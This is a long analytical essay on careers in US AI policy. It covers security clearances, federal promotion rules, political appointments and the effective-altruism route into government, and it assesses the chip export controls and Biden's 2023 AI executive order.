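If a criminal group stole a powerful AI model and used it to attack hospitals, the government might need help within days from the people who know the model best, who probably work for the company that built it. LawAI examined this sort of problem in 2025 and judged that an AI crisis this serious could plausibly happen within two to five years.

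The ordinary process is far too slow when the government needs outside experts quickly. LawAI found that even the faster ways of hiring them routinely take three to six months. A secret clearance typically takes several months, and a top secret clearance with SCI access takes at least six and often a year or more. One interviewee said the defense department had begun issuing interim clearances within days or weeks, but other agencies might not grant the access the experts would need.

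LawAI's most ambitious proposal is a reserve corps of experts who keep their normal jobs, obtain clearances in advance and train together. It also recommends a fast track for AI specialists, more useful interim clearances, and common rules on past drug use, with waivers for people whose skills the government badly needs. Several experts thought the drug rules excluded or discouraged good candidates, particularly in Silicon Valley. That sounds right, but the study doesn't estimate how many candidates were affected.

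Clearing a reserve of people before an emergency is the most convincing idea because they wouldn't have to wait for clearance during one. The White House ordered a reserve of this kind in June 2026. A fast track would still help anyone such a reserve had missed, but it would need more investigators to avoid delaying everyone else's clearances.

A clearance wouldn't remove conflicts of interest. Federal criminal law bars government employees, including temporary ones, from working on matters that directly affect their own financial interests. An engineer who owns stock in a company whose model was stolen might need a waiver to help investigate, even if they were the best person for the job. LawAI suggests that agencies settle such conflicts in advance too. Its proposal doesn't address the many AI experts in the United States who aren't citizens, so even a well-run reserve would lack some of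 the people who understand the models best.

### A machine learning PhD applies

Suppose an American finishes a machine learning PhD in December 2026 and gets a conditional offer from the NSA for a job that requires a top secret clearance, SCI access and a polygraph. They smoked marijuana most weekends until October 2025. They have written papers with a professor in Toronto and with a close friend at a university in Beijing.

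Their past marijuana use is probably manageable. They stopped 14 months ago, which satisfies the one-year rule from Baker's speaker but is well short of 80,000 Hours' five years. They should report all of it, estimate honestly how often they smoked, and be ready to sign a statement that they won't use it again. If they had stopped in August 2026 instead, it would be better to wait until August 2027 to sign the SF-86, unless the NSA's recruiters told them otherwise.

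The friend in Beijing is a harder problem than the professor in Toronto. The applicant should write down when they met the friend, how often they talk, who funded their joint research and whether the university works with the Chinese military. They don't need to end the friendship, and suddenly cutting off contact just before applying might look odd. But if the two share an apartment lease or a startup, the applicant should talk to a clearance lawyer before going further. The applicant should also list the professor on the form if their contact is close and continuing, though this will probably cause little trouble.

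If the applicant submitted the form in early January 2027 and the case took as long as the average contractor's, they would get a decision on the top secret clearance in early September. Their foreign contacts make a slow investigation more likely. If the investigation took 217 days, the estimate for the slowest tenth, instead of the usual 97, the whole process would take 363 days, plus any extra time for SCI approval and the polygraph.

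They should accept the NSA's offer and find other paid work for the coming year. They would learn the most at an AI company, but they should ask about stock before signing, because it could create a conflict of interest later. Testing models at NIST would be closer to the NSA job, and they could keep doing it if the NSA turned them down, provided NIST doesn't require a clearance.

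## Rising: influence against slow promotion

Someone who joins an agency at GS-9 with a master's degree is five promotions away from GS-15, the top ordinary grade. For more than 70 years, federal rules made most employees wait at least a year before each promotion. The advisers knew promotion was slow, so they also collected advice on speeding it up and on what an official could achieve in the meantime.

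### The grades and the one-year wait

The General Schedule covers about 1.5 million white-collar employees, according to OPM's *General Schedule*. Each grade has ten steps, each worth about 3 percent of salary, and an employee who stays in one grade normally takes 18 years to move from the first step to the tenth. A promotion to the next grade is generally worth at least two steps.

Congress introduced the one-year wait in 1950, during the Korean War, to keep the civil service from filling up with high-grade jobs as it had in the Second World War. The law expired in 1978, but the wait survived in regulations. According to eCFR's *Time-In-Grade Restrictions*, the government's online text of the rule, agency heads could waive the wait if they had trouble filling a job, and employees could avoid it by competing in an open examination.

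OPM tried to abolish the wait in the 1990s and again in 2008, but it withdrew the 2008 final rule the next year, before the rule took effect. It tried once more in May 2026, arguing in *Elimination of Time in Grade* (2026) that the wait kept capable people out of jobs they could already do. The final rule followed on October 19, and agencies can now promote people as soon as they meet the qualification standards for the job, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026).

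This will probably speed up promotion less than it seems to. The qualification standards still generally require a year of experience at the level of the next lower grade, or in some cases equivalent education. Someone who did comparable work before joining the government can now use that experience to move up sooner, but someone who learned everything on the job may still need the year. Agencies can also keep their own waiting periods. Most intelligence jobs are in the excepted service, the part of the civil service outside the standard hiring system, where the wait stopped applying after the law expired in 1978.

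The Navy's weapons laboratory at China Lake, California, replaced the grades with broad pay bands, and OPM found that its employees moved up more slowly than people on the General Schedule, at least at first. This suggests that employees elsewhere were probably waiting more for vacancies and their managers' approval than for a required period to pass.

### Selection into the SES

The SES is the level above GS-15. Candidates apply for a particular vacancy and normally need experience at about the GS-15 level, but no minimum time in that grade. An agency board ranks the applicants, the agency chooses one, and an OPM-run review board must certify that the person can lead. New members serve a year on probation.

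In 2025, President Trump gave political appointees more say over this process by ordering agencies to make them a majority on the boards that rank applicants. OPM also rewrote the five qualities that candidates must show, which now include a commitment to "the principles of the American founding" as well as older requirements such as leading people and achieving results.

### A 2019 graduate and the main dates in AI policy

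Suppose someone finishes a master's degree in 2019 and starts work at GS-9 that July. The first promotion in professional jobs usually skips GS-10. With a promotion every year, this person reaches GS-11 in 2020 and GS-15 in July 2024. Very few people rise that fast, so the table also shows someone who spends two years at each grade and reaches GS-15 in 2029.

| Date | Event in AI policy | Grade on the fastest path | Grade with two years at each |
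|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on exports of advanced AI chips | GS-13 | GS-11 |
| October 2023 | President Biden's executive order on AI | GS-14 | GS-12 |
| October 2024 | Biden's national security memorandum on AI | GS-15 | GS-12 |
| July 2025 | Trump's AI Action Plan | GS-15 | GS-13 |
| June 2026 | Trump's order on testing frontier models | GS-15 | GS-13 |

Getting into the SES would take much longer. Its career members are, on average, in their mid-fifties with about 20 years of federal service. Those averages cover everyone in the SES, so people are younger when they join. Suppose the average member joined six years ago, at about 49 and after 14 years of service. The 2019 graduate could then expect to join in 2033 based on length of service, or in 2040 based on age if they finished the degree at 28.

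By either estimate, a person who followed the advice in 2019 would not have become a senior executive by any date in the table. Even if 80,000 Hours were right that an employee can expect to spend 6 percent of a career in the SES, those years would come at the end. Anyone who joined in 2019 to influence the first wave of AI policy had to do it from the middle grades or find a faster route to a senior position.

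### Conflicting testimony on promotion

80,000 Hours heard different things about how fast people rise. People who understood government careers expected ambitious entrants to reach influential jobs much sooner than usual. Others suggested that promotion would generally take longer than in other industries because government is often less meritocratic. (In a footnote, 80,000 Hours observed that this would be good news for anyone worse than the typical federal employee, and advised such people to stay out of most government jobs.)

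Both claims could be true, because they involve different comparisons. An ambitious analyst might reach GS-15 in eight years, which is fast by government standards, since most colleagues take 15 years or never get there. At a technology company, the same analyst might have been running a department after five years.

The civil servants 80,000 Hours asked thought promotion in government was perhaps less meritocratic than in industry or academia, but that the people best suited to the work were still more likely to rise. 80,000 Hours suspected that government selects more for social intelligence, so some of what looks like a lack of merit may be a different idea of merit. An official who needs six offices to agree to a proposal is more useful if those offices like dealing with them. One official quoted in *Takeaways on US Policy Careers (Part 1)* said that trying to stay in an ideological bubble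 is a great way to get nothing done.

None of this testimony includes promotion data, and 80,000 Hours doesn't say how many people held each view. Officials who have done well are also likely to think the system rewards ability, and people who quit in frustration are harder to find and interview. The pessimists deserve more weight on timing. Even if an ambitious entrant reached the SES in half the usual 14 years, a 2019 graduate would have got there in 2026.

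Two changes this fall could affect who gets ahead. OPM limited high performance ratings to 40 percent of employees, according to Federal News Network's *OPM sets 40% cap on high performance ratings for federal employees* (2026). The limit may make a top rating mean more, but it could hurt people in unusually strong teams. The end of the one-year wait also makes other qualifications more important. *OPM is ending a promotion rule* (Tarquinii, 2026), a commentary by a former federal personnel chief, argues that managers should pay closer attention to who gets the assignments that make employees competitive. A newcomer who wants to rise would do well to ask for those assignments instead of waiting for a manager to notice.

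### Influence before seniority

Senior officials deal with far more subjects than they can master. *Takeaways on US Policy Careers (Part 1)* describes them as having more crises than time to think, and one professional said that a cabinet secretary who achieves one or two things beyond responding to crises counts as a success. Officials at this level rely on people below them to explain what is happening and what they could do about it.

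A GS-12 who understands AI can have a lot of influence over a decision that someone else makes. A deputy secretary who has ten minutes to prepare for a meeting about AI exports will probably read one page. Whoever writes that page chooses which options to include and which risk to mention first. The deputy secretary may reject the analyst's preferred option, but is unlikely to choose one that isn't on the page.

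People with technical backgrounds may get this kind of work sooner than they expect. 80,000 Hours heard stories of scientists being given responsibility for important subjects outside their field because colleagues assumed they knew the most about anything scientific. They may not know enough to do this well, so a machine learning graduate asked to cover nuclear fusion, for example, should consult a specialist.

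Credit for drafting is easiest to trace in research agencies, where a program won't start unless a particular manager pushes for it. One speaker in *Takeaways on US Policy Careers (Part 1)* was confident that about $15 million had moved because of them. The effect of getting a word into a speech is much harder to trace.

### Stopping harmful proposals

80,000 Hours' interviewees had stopped harmful policies more often than they had caused remarkably good ones, and the organization expected the same pattern among officials working on AI.

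The way agencies approve proposals helps explain why. Before a significant policy goes out, the drafting office usually sends it to other offices and agencies with an interest in it, and any of them can object. If a proposal needs the agreement of ten offices, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of agreeing, it has only a 35 percent chance of passing without an objection. An official may be able to stop or change a proposal by persuading only their own office, but needs all ten to agree to start one.

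Many bad proposals are mistakes that nobody wants to defend. A draft rule might require AI companies to publish full results from tests for dangerous abilities. If an analyst at the Department of Energy points out that the results would show which questions about nuclear weapons a model answers correctly, the drafters will probably be grateful. The companies can send those results to the government instead, and the rest of the rule can go ahead.

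It is also easier to know which policies to oppose than which to propose. 80,000 Hours thought it fairly unclear how an official should use influence over AI for good, except perhaps to prevent obviously bad things. A newcomer can see that a safety requirement has a loophole without having a complete theory of how to govern AI.

The interviewees' stories may overstate their influence, though, because another reviewer might have caught the same mistake, or the proposal might have failed for lack of money. Officials can also block a good policy because they believe it is harmful, and an analyst who is unconvinced by safety concerns can stop a safety rule through the same procedure used to stop careless ones. Officials get little recognition for preventing a policy, so those who are good at this work may have trouble showing it when they apply for promotion.

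Having more careful people in the middle ranks could help even if none of them claimed credit. Baker's notes compare a crisis to drawing people from an urn, since nobody knows beforehand who will be in the room. If one in ten of the eligible officials understands the risks of advanced AI, a meeting of eight chosen at random has a 57 percent chance of including at least one who does. If one in twenty does, the chance is 34 percent. Real meetings aren't random, but the calculation shows how a few dozen extra people in the right offices could matter before any of them became senior.

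### What the climb costs

The advisers acknowledged that most senior officials need to know about many subjects besides AI, so anyone who wants to join them will probably spend most of their time on other things. 80,000 Hours thought some of that experience would still be useful, since a person who gets a water regulation through six agencies learns how to get an AI regulation through them. But working on other subjects is a poor use of time if an important AI decision is only a few years away.

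Officials also have to carry out policies they disagree with, which may include AI policies they think are dangerous. They could reasonably do this if they expected to make the policy somewhat safer, or to still be in government when a better one came along. They should decide beforehand what they would resign over, because each small compromise is easier to justify than resigning.

The more senior jobs have long hours, and 80,000 Hours found that people who want to advance quickly often work up to 80 hours a week. The pay doesn't make up for the hours. A GS-14 at step 5 in Washington earns $163,104 in 2026, which is $78.15 an hour for a normal working year and about half that for someone who regularly works 80-hour weeks. AI companies would pay many of the same people much more.

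National security work has an additional burden, because staff may read raw intelligence about weapons and human rights abuses all day, and good news usually means that something terrible hasn't happened. A professional in the field recommended a naturally cheerful temperament, which seems sensible.

### Leaving for a think tank, or following a patron

80,000 Hours thought that particularly talented and hardworking people might rise faster in a think tank or university and then enter government at a higher level. Think tanks can promote people without waiting for a federal vacancy, and their researchers publish under their own names. Think tanks also employ former officials whose party is out of power, so a junior researcher may work alongside someone who will be hiring for an agency in two years.

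A researcher can also influence policy before returning to government. One think tank doubted the common claim that China was spending far more than the United States on AI and produced a better estimate, after which officials stopped repeating the claim. But funders often set a think tank's agenda, and some know less about the subject than the researchers do. A researcher can spend several years writing reports that please a donor but no official reads. 80,000 Hours also warned that the route from a think tank or university into a political appointment is extremely competitive.

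People who had worked in government also regularly advised 80,000 Hours, in interviews, that it helps to find someone who is rising quickly and could become the most senior official in the field, win that person's trust, and become indispensable to them. They thought that doing this well, with some luck in the choice of mentor, could lead to a larger impact faster than almost any other route.

Senior officials are too busy to assess strangers, so they tend to bring along people they already trust. Suppose a mentor has a one-in-four chance of reaching the top job and would take a particular aide along half the time. The aide then has a one-in-eight chance of working next to the most powerful official in the field, perhaps while still in their thirties. These odds are invented, but few people could get comparable access that early by earning one promotion at a time.

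The mentor may also fail, retire or lose a political fight, and chiefs change often in places such as the Pentagon's AI office. The advice is in tension with 80,000 Hours' warning in the same article that scheming can do harm and that people shouldn't act out of identity-based loyalties. Working hard for an able boss is fine, but an aide whose career depends on that boss may hesitate to say that the boss's favorite AI policy is a mistake. The best choice is probably a mentor the aide would be glad to have helped even if the mentor never got promoted.

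### Political appointments

A political appointment is the quickest way to a senior post, since appointees can come straight from a company, campaign or university. Appointments fall into four main types, and the number of each varies by administration.

| Type | Number | Who chooses | Typical posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate-confirmed | 1,300 | The president, with the Senate's approval | Secretaries and under secretaries, OSTP's director |
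| Presidential, without a Senate vote | 400 | The president | Senior White House staff |
| Noncareer SES | 700 | Agency heads, with White House approval | Deputy assistant secretaries |
| Schedule C | 1,500 | Agency heads, with White House approval | Special assistants, speechwriters |

In July 2025 Trump added Schedule G, for policy jobs that the existing types of appointment didn't cover. Schedule C is the most realistic type for someone in their twenties or early thirties. Its posts are GS-15 or below, but a special assistant who sees the secretary every morning may have more influence than a career official two grades higher.

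Applicants send a résumé to the presidential transition team or, after the inauguration, to the White House personnel office. Those who get an interview also fill in questionnaires about their past. After a preliminary offer, they submit forms for a background investigation and disclose their finances. Ethics officials then check for conflicts of interest, and a person who owns stock in an AI company may have to sell it. Some appointees then face a Senate hearing, and all take an oath at the end.

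Most applicants never get an interview. In the days after the 2008 election, 253,000 people submitted résumés to Barack Obama's transition team, about 63 for each of the roughly 4,000 posts, not counting the people who applied later. The odds are much better for someone who worked on the campaign or knows a person already choosing staff than for everyone else. A candidate with no connections can at least name the particular posts they could fill, which are listed in the Plum Book, a directory of appointed and other senior positions that the government publishes every four years.

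The larger drawback comes later, because working for one party's administration closes off most appointments under the other, and possibly jobs at nonprofits that lean the other way. In its newer profile, 80,000 Hours warns that even a history of donations to one party effectively rules out many jobs with the other. Someone who joined the Biden administration in January 2021 to work on AI had at most four years of influence. They were out of government when the 2026 orders were issued, and they can't expect another appointment before January 2029, and only then if a Democrat wins.

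80,000 Hours suggested staying apolitical as a civil servant and taking a political role only if a very senior one came up. This keeps more options open, but it makes such an appointment harder to get, since campaigns reward people who helped early. Some appointees become career officials, which critics call burrowing in, but this is rare and makes the next administration suspicious. For most people who care more about AI than about either party, it seems best to avoid partisan ties until they are offered a particular job that is worth the years they may have to spend outside government.

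### Matheny's rise, and how typical it was

Jason Matheny is the best-known example of someone from effective altruism who rose quickly in government. He joined IARPA as a program manager in 2009. According to the Computer History Museum's *Jason Matheny*, he then became associate office director, office director and, in 2015, director of the agency.

In 2019 Matheny founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, a think tank that soon became a source of AI expertise for Washington policymakers. He moved to the White House in 2021 to work on technology and national security for the NSC and OSTP, and left in 2022 to become president of RAND, a large research organization that works largely for the government.

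Matheny rose from program manager to director in six years, only a year longer than the 2019 graduate would need to get from GS-9 to GS-15 on the fastest path, but did not start at GS-9. By 2009 Matheny had a doctorate in applied economics, master's degrees in public health and business, and experience at the World Bank, Oxford, Princeton and two biotechnology companies. IARPA still hires program managers near the top of the GS pay scale, and its latest notice lists the GS-15 salary range for Washington.

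Senior posts at IARPA were also unusually open. Managers left after three to five years, so anyone willing to stay and run an office had fewer rivals than at an agency where people remained for decades. But there was only one director. If an agency had 20 program managers who each stayed four years, and changed its director every four years, at most one program manager in 20 could go on to lead it. The true share must have been lower, because some directors came from elsewhere.

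Rob Rahmer's rise from contractor to office director at IARPA is perhaps a more realistic example of what a very good program manager can hope for, although it was also unusual. Most people who run a program well will leave after one term with useful experience and contacts, and won't be running an agency six years later.

Matheny's later moves are easier to copy. Working at the think tank between government jobs kept him close to policy and made the next job more likely, a pattern 80,000 Hours recommended. It worked especially well for him because he had left government as the director of an agency. Someone who leaves as a GS-12 will find it harder to return two levels higher, though a few good publications on a subject that officials suddenly care about could make that possible.

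### Job security since 2025

Civil servants used to accept slow promotion and modest pay in return for jobs that were very hard to lose. Since 2025 the administration has loosened promotion rules and made those jobs much easier to lose.

The federal civilian workforce shrank by roughly a tenth in 2025, mostly because people resigned or retired under pressure. Agencies also fired more than 20,000 employees who were still on probation. Most were recent hires, but some were experienced employees who had become easier to fire because they had just moved to a better job. OPM has since written the paid leave it used in that year's resignation program into permanent regulations, according to Federal News Network's *OPM cements rule allowing paid leave for ‘workforce realignment’ reasons* (2026).

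The most important change for people in policy jobs is Schedule Policy/Career, which took effect in March 2026. It is a new category for career employees whose work influences policy, and agencies can fire the people in it at will. It revives Schedule F, which Trump created in October 2020 and Biden canceled. OPM expected about 50,000 positions to move into it, and Trump has since issued an executive order to carry it out. Holtzman Vogel's *New Federal Rule Removes Civil Service Protections for High-Ranking Career Employees*, a law firm's summary, quotes the government's aim of removing people who perform poorly or "obstruct the democratic process by intentionally subverting Presidential directives."

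Other employees have also lost protection. Wagner (2026) reports in *OPM finalizes 'Nixonian' rule centralizing and enabling some federal firings* that OPM can now remove people anywhere in government over their conduct or suitability, with few ways to appeal. Further rules move several kinds of appeal from the independent Merit Systems Protection Board to OPM itself (Wagner, 2026, *OPM finalizes rules expanding its power over RIFs, employee appeals*). An employee whom the president wanted removed could therefore have to appeal to an agency whose director works for the president.

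Length of service counts for less in layoffs, too. New layoff rules took effect on September 2, 2026, and OPM had planned for them to put performance ahead of seniority. This would help a talented newcomer whose boss gives them a good rating. But combined with the 40 percent limit on high ratings, it could put a competent official with 20 years of service near the top of a layoff list.

Courts still offer officials some protection against unlawful firing. In October 2026 a federal judge found that the administration had unlawfully fired Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor, in 2025, and awarded her five months of back pay. But the ruling came more than a year after the firing, and a court can't give an official back the chance to influence decisions made in the meantime.

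The new terms may be better than the old ones for an ambitious person who expects the important decisions on AI to be made within a few years. Such a person can be promoted as soon as they qualify, many experienced rivals have left, and they never planned to stay for a pension. The new terms are clearly worse for someone who wanted to spend 20 years becoming the official everybody trusts on autonomous weapons.

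It also makes the most common kind of good influence, stopping harmful proposals, riskier, because officials who do this have to be willing to tell their superiors that an idea is bad. Objecting before a decision is an ordinary part of the job and very different from sabotaging an order afterward, but a fearful official may not trust a political boss to see the difference. Some will keep quiet about a flaw they would have pointed out in 2019. Because the new schedule covers jobs that influence policy, the promotion that finally gives the 2019 graduate influence over AI may also remove their protection against being fired for using that influence.

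## What the route achieved and what harm it risked

Most of the officials with the best-documented influence on AI policy in the early 2020s did not rise slowly through the government grades. Several moved into the White House in 2021 from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown University think tank that Matheny had founded, and worked on the October 2022 controls on chip exports to China. RAND, which Matheny was leading by then, contributed to President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. These two policies are the strongest evidence that the route worked, although it's less clear how much the career advice contributed.

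### CSET as a way into government

Open Philanthropy gave CSET $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. CSET's researchers included Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan, who co-wrote reports urging the United States and its allies to restrict the flow of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Wire China (2025), a news magazine that interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials, reported that by 2021 all three had joined the Biden administration, along with Matheny and other former CSET staff, working at the NSC and OSTP. Chris McGuire, who had led research at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, joined too.

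A new administration has to fill many policy jobs quickly, and CSET's researchers had already published proposals it could use. But the people who went from CSET to senior government jobs already had other experience. Chhabra, for example, had also been a speechwriter to the secretary of defense, a director at the NSC and the head of a project at the Brookings Institution, according to USCC's *Tarun Chhabra Bio* (2026).

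The Wire China doesn't connect any of these appointments with advice from effective altruists. Buchanan was closer to being an adviser, since 80,000 Hours thanks him for comments on its article about AI policy careers. Jeff Alstott's career fits the recommended route better. He managed research programs at IARPA, worked in the Biden White House with Matheny and then joined RAND, but there is no public evidence that he took this route because of a career guide.

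### What the chip controls did

The Commerce Department announced the controls on October 7, 2022. American companies now needed a license to sell China the most powerful AI chips or the equipment to make advanced chips, and the department would normally refuse one. The rule also restricted Americans from helping Chinese factories produce such chips. To stop foreign companies from filling the gap, it covered their products made with American technology. *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability* points out that nearly every high-end chip in the world has some connection to the United States, so the rule applied very widely.

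Several former officials told The Wire China that Chhabra was a key architect of the policy and got the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State to cooperate. The Aspen Security Forum's speaker biography, *Tarun Chhabra*, also credits Chhabra with leading the development of export control policy. Such biographies tend to be generous, but this one matches the former officials' accounts.

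The first version had a serious loophole. It restricted only chips that combined high processing power with fast connections to other chips, because training a large model takes thousands of chips working together. Nvidia responded with the A800, which kept the processing power of its banned A100 but had slower connections, so China could buy it legally. The Commerce Department closed this loophole in October 2023. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes such workarounds to technical blind spots and too much reliance on fixed thresholds, and also describes smuggling. Nvidia's revenue from China almost tripled from 2022 to 2024, though China's share of the company's total revenue fell from 21 to 13 percent.

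### Whether the controls would have happened anyway

Some tightening was very likely under any president. Trump's first administration restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 and, after finding that companies could avoid the rule by shipping from outside the United States, extended it to foreign-made chips in 2020. It also blacklisted China's leading chipmaker and pressed the Netherlands to withhold its best chipmaking machines from China. The national security commission recommended more controls in 2021, and Republicans in Congress wanted Biden to go further than he did. Biden's staff had instructions to work on controls for chipmaking equipment during the transition, so the CSET group didn't have to persuade a reluctant president.

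The group probably affected the controls' scope and timing more. The instructions from the transition concerned equipment, and the plan to restrict AI chips themselves was an extension. The ban on selling those chips surprised even people who followed the industry closely. Swanson (2022), in *Biden Administration Clamps Down on China's Access to Chip Technology*, contrasted the new rules with Trump's approach, which experts had considered aggressive but scattershot. Officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's H100, which was about to enter full production. They went ahead without the Netherlands and Japan, which agreed in January 2023 to follow.

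A reasonable guess is that another administration would have restricted more equipment anyway but taken longer to restrict AI chips as a class. Even a one-year delay would have let Chinese companies stock up on H100s.

### What remains of the controls

The basic license requirement has survived two changes of policy under Trump, but what a Chinese company can buy has changed repeatedly.

| Date | Change | Effect |
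|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Ban on the chips Nvidia had modified for China | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Biden's "diffusion" rule on AI chip sales worldwide | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Trump's repeal of the diffusion rule | Looser outside China |
| August 2025 | Sales of Nvidia's H20 to China, with 15 percent for the government | Looser |
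| January 2026 | Case-by-case licenses for the more powerful H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | New limits on chips for overseas data centers | Tighter |

The January 2026 change, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), mattered most. By May 11, the bureau had approved 879,868 chips of the H200's class for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number requested, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, which the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military, account for 272,000 of them. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing sources, that the bureau's head had pressed staff to approve sales faster.

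Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter but has since stopped shipping them, even though the US approved the sales, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). On November 16 the Commerce Department also acted against Chinese companies that train models on American chips in other countries. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil will need new licenses because of the risk of diversion.

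Few of the people who designed the controls are still in government to defend them. Trump closed the NSC directorate that had coordinated the controls, and by September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security had lost at least 30 percent of the staff who worked on export policy and licenses. The October 2022 rule is still in place, but the president now decides how strict it is, sometimes as part of a trade negotiation.

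### The 2023 executive order

Biden's order of October 30, 2023 required companies training the most powerful models to tell the government about their plans and safety tests. The initial threshold was 10²⁶ calculations during training, more than any known model had used at the time. The order also gave agencies dozens of tasks. NIST set up the AI Safety Institute to test models and write guidance, with a consortium of about 200 companies and other groups to advise on the order's priorities, according to Nover.

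RAND's part became public that December. According to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023), Politico reported that RAND had played a key role in drafting the order, including its reporting requirements. In a letter to Matheny on the Senate Commerce Committee's website (2024), Senator Ted Cruz accused RAND of an "outsized role", especially in the part on safety. Matheny had openly said that RAND helped the White House, while a spokesperson described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. These accounts agree that RAND contributed but differ on how much.

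Biden would almost certainly have issued some order on AI in 2023 even without RAND. ChatGPT had made the subject urgent for politicians, and leading companies had already promised the White House in July to test their models. RAND more plausibly influenced the details, such as who had to report and what they had to disclose.

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. That February, Fortune (2025) reported that the AI Safety Institute was also at risk because most of its staff were on probation and easy to fire. The institute survived, but the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and dropped its emphasis on safety.

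In February 2025 Vice President Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" wouldn't win the AI future, but the administration later became more interested in testing. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes how a new frontier model made officials reconsider, and in June 2026 Trump signed the order on giving the government early access to such models. So some federal testing would probably have come without Biden's order, once a model was alarming enough. The lasting contribution of Biden's order was a testing center that by then already had staff and agreements with the leading companies, even if the NSA then got the more important job.

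### How many people followed the advice

80,000 Hours wanted about 200 people to pursue these careers, but its article doesn't say how many did. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* lists $2,869,940 for that year's fellows but not how many there were. Assuming each fellow cost about $200,000 in salary, training and other expenses, the money would have paid for roughly 14, which is consistent with press reports in October 2023 of "more than a dozen" AI fellows funded by Open Philanthropy.

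None of these figures measures how many people entered the executive branch because of the advice. The fellows worked in Congress, agencies and think tanks, and some would have gone to Washington anyway. Other readers of the guides may have joined an agency without telling anyone why.

The success rate can't be calculated because the number of people who followed the advice is unknown. Suppose five of them had a large effect on policy. The rate would be an excellent 10 percent if 50 people had tried, but only half a percent if 1,000 had. Newspaper articles about the five would be the same in either case.

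Those articles exist because the chip controls affected Nvidia, China and several allies, so reporters wanted to know who was behind them. Reporters don't investigate memos that went unread. Résumés don't show impact either, since a fellow who spent a year scheduling meetings can still list an impressive office. Some good work also goes unseen, particularly when it is classified or stops a bad proposal. But 80,000 Hours itself expected the typical entrant to have little impact, and that is probably true of most of the people missing from the record.

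Critics alarmed by the network don't correct for this bias, because they also have a reason to focus on the most powerful people. Like recruiters, they want to show that the route leads to the White House.

### The harms the advisers foresaw

The advisers knew that people in these jobs could do damage, and they worried most that presenting AI to officials as a source of strategic advantage could feed an arms race. An official who hears that AI will decide which country leads the world may conclude that the military needs it sooner. A rival then sees the new spending and increases its own, and both have less time for safety.

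80,000 Hours included a version of this warning in its article and credited Buchanan with an important addition. A country that decides not to race also has to convince its rival that it isn't racing, and in international security such attempts often fail because the rival misreads what it sees. Buchanan later joined an administration whose national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as chips. Chinese officials could have read that statement accurately and still concluded that they were in a race.

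The advisers also worried that poor work could discredit the field. The diffusion rule is perhaps an example. It was more than 200 pages long, applied far beyond China, and came out in the Biden administration's last days. Even some people who supported the 2022 controls may have found it hard to defend. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, campaigned against it, and the Commerce Department announced its repeal five days after one of his posts. A narrower rule might have survived, though a new administration that wanted a change could have found another reason to repeal it.

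One person's misconduct could also hurt everyone associated with a small community. 80,000 Hours was thinking of people who behaved badly in government when it told readers to be honest and avoid scheming. The damage came instead from a donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive who was effective altruism's best-known supporter. His exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. Officials and fellows who had nothing to do with FTX then had to explain their connection to a movement that many people in Washington knew mainly because of him.

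### Did security framing feed the rivalry with China?

Critics of the security framing can point to China's response to the chip controls. Its foreign ministry accused the United States of trying to "wantonly hobble Chinese enterprises", AIP reported. China also retaliated by restricting exports of minerals that American manufacturers need. The New York Times' *The Sunday Read* likened the controls to a declaration of economic war. According to The Wire China, Biden told his staff to "go for the jugular" in technological competition with China, although he wanted the controls to be narrow.

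The controls may also have strengthened the Chinese chip industry they were meant to hold back. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* argues that China responded with a national effort to stop relying on Western chips. Chinese companies that would have preferred Nvidia had to buy from Huawei, which gave Huawei money and experience. If China eventually makes enough good chips, the United States will have lost both the sales and the ability to cut off supplies.

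Security arguments also tend to favor military uses. Officials who justify a policy by saying that AI will decide future wars have difficulty telling their own armed forces to go slowly. The national security commission recommended both chip controls and faster military adoption of AI, and many officials found both convincing. An AI safety specialist who uses the language of national security to get a meeting may help those officials win an argument for autonomous weapons.

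Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI plan, made a different objection. He said the controls were really about economic competition and that the Chinese military would get the computing power it needed whatever happened to ordinary Chinese companies. If he's right, the controls have provoked China without doing much for the security goal that justified them.

Supporters have good answers to some of this. China wanted to make its own advanced chips long before 2022, and the first Trump administration had given it strong reasons to hurry. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told lawmakers that China would make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year, far fewer than it needed. The bureau has since approved more than four times as many H200-class chips for companies with Chinese ties, which suggests that the shortage was real. Sullivan argues that the United States should never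 give up the military and intelligence advantages of frontier AI. In testimony previewed in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic official to testify on how US can lead on AI*, Chhabra argued that the earlier effort hadn't gone far or fast enough to prevent stockpiling, so allies should match American controls.

Another argument for a lead is that a country well ahead has time to slow down when a model looks dangerous. The argument holds only if the leader would use the time that way. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra, who now leads national security policy at Anthropic, describes races to build the best models, spread them around the world and put them to use. A country trying to win all three has little room to pause.

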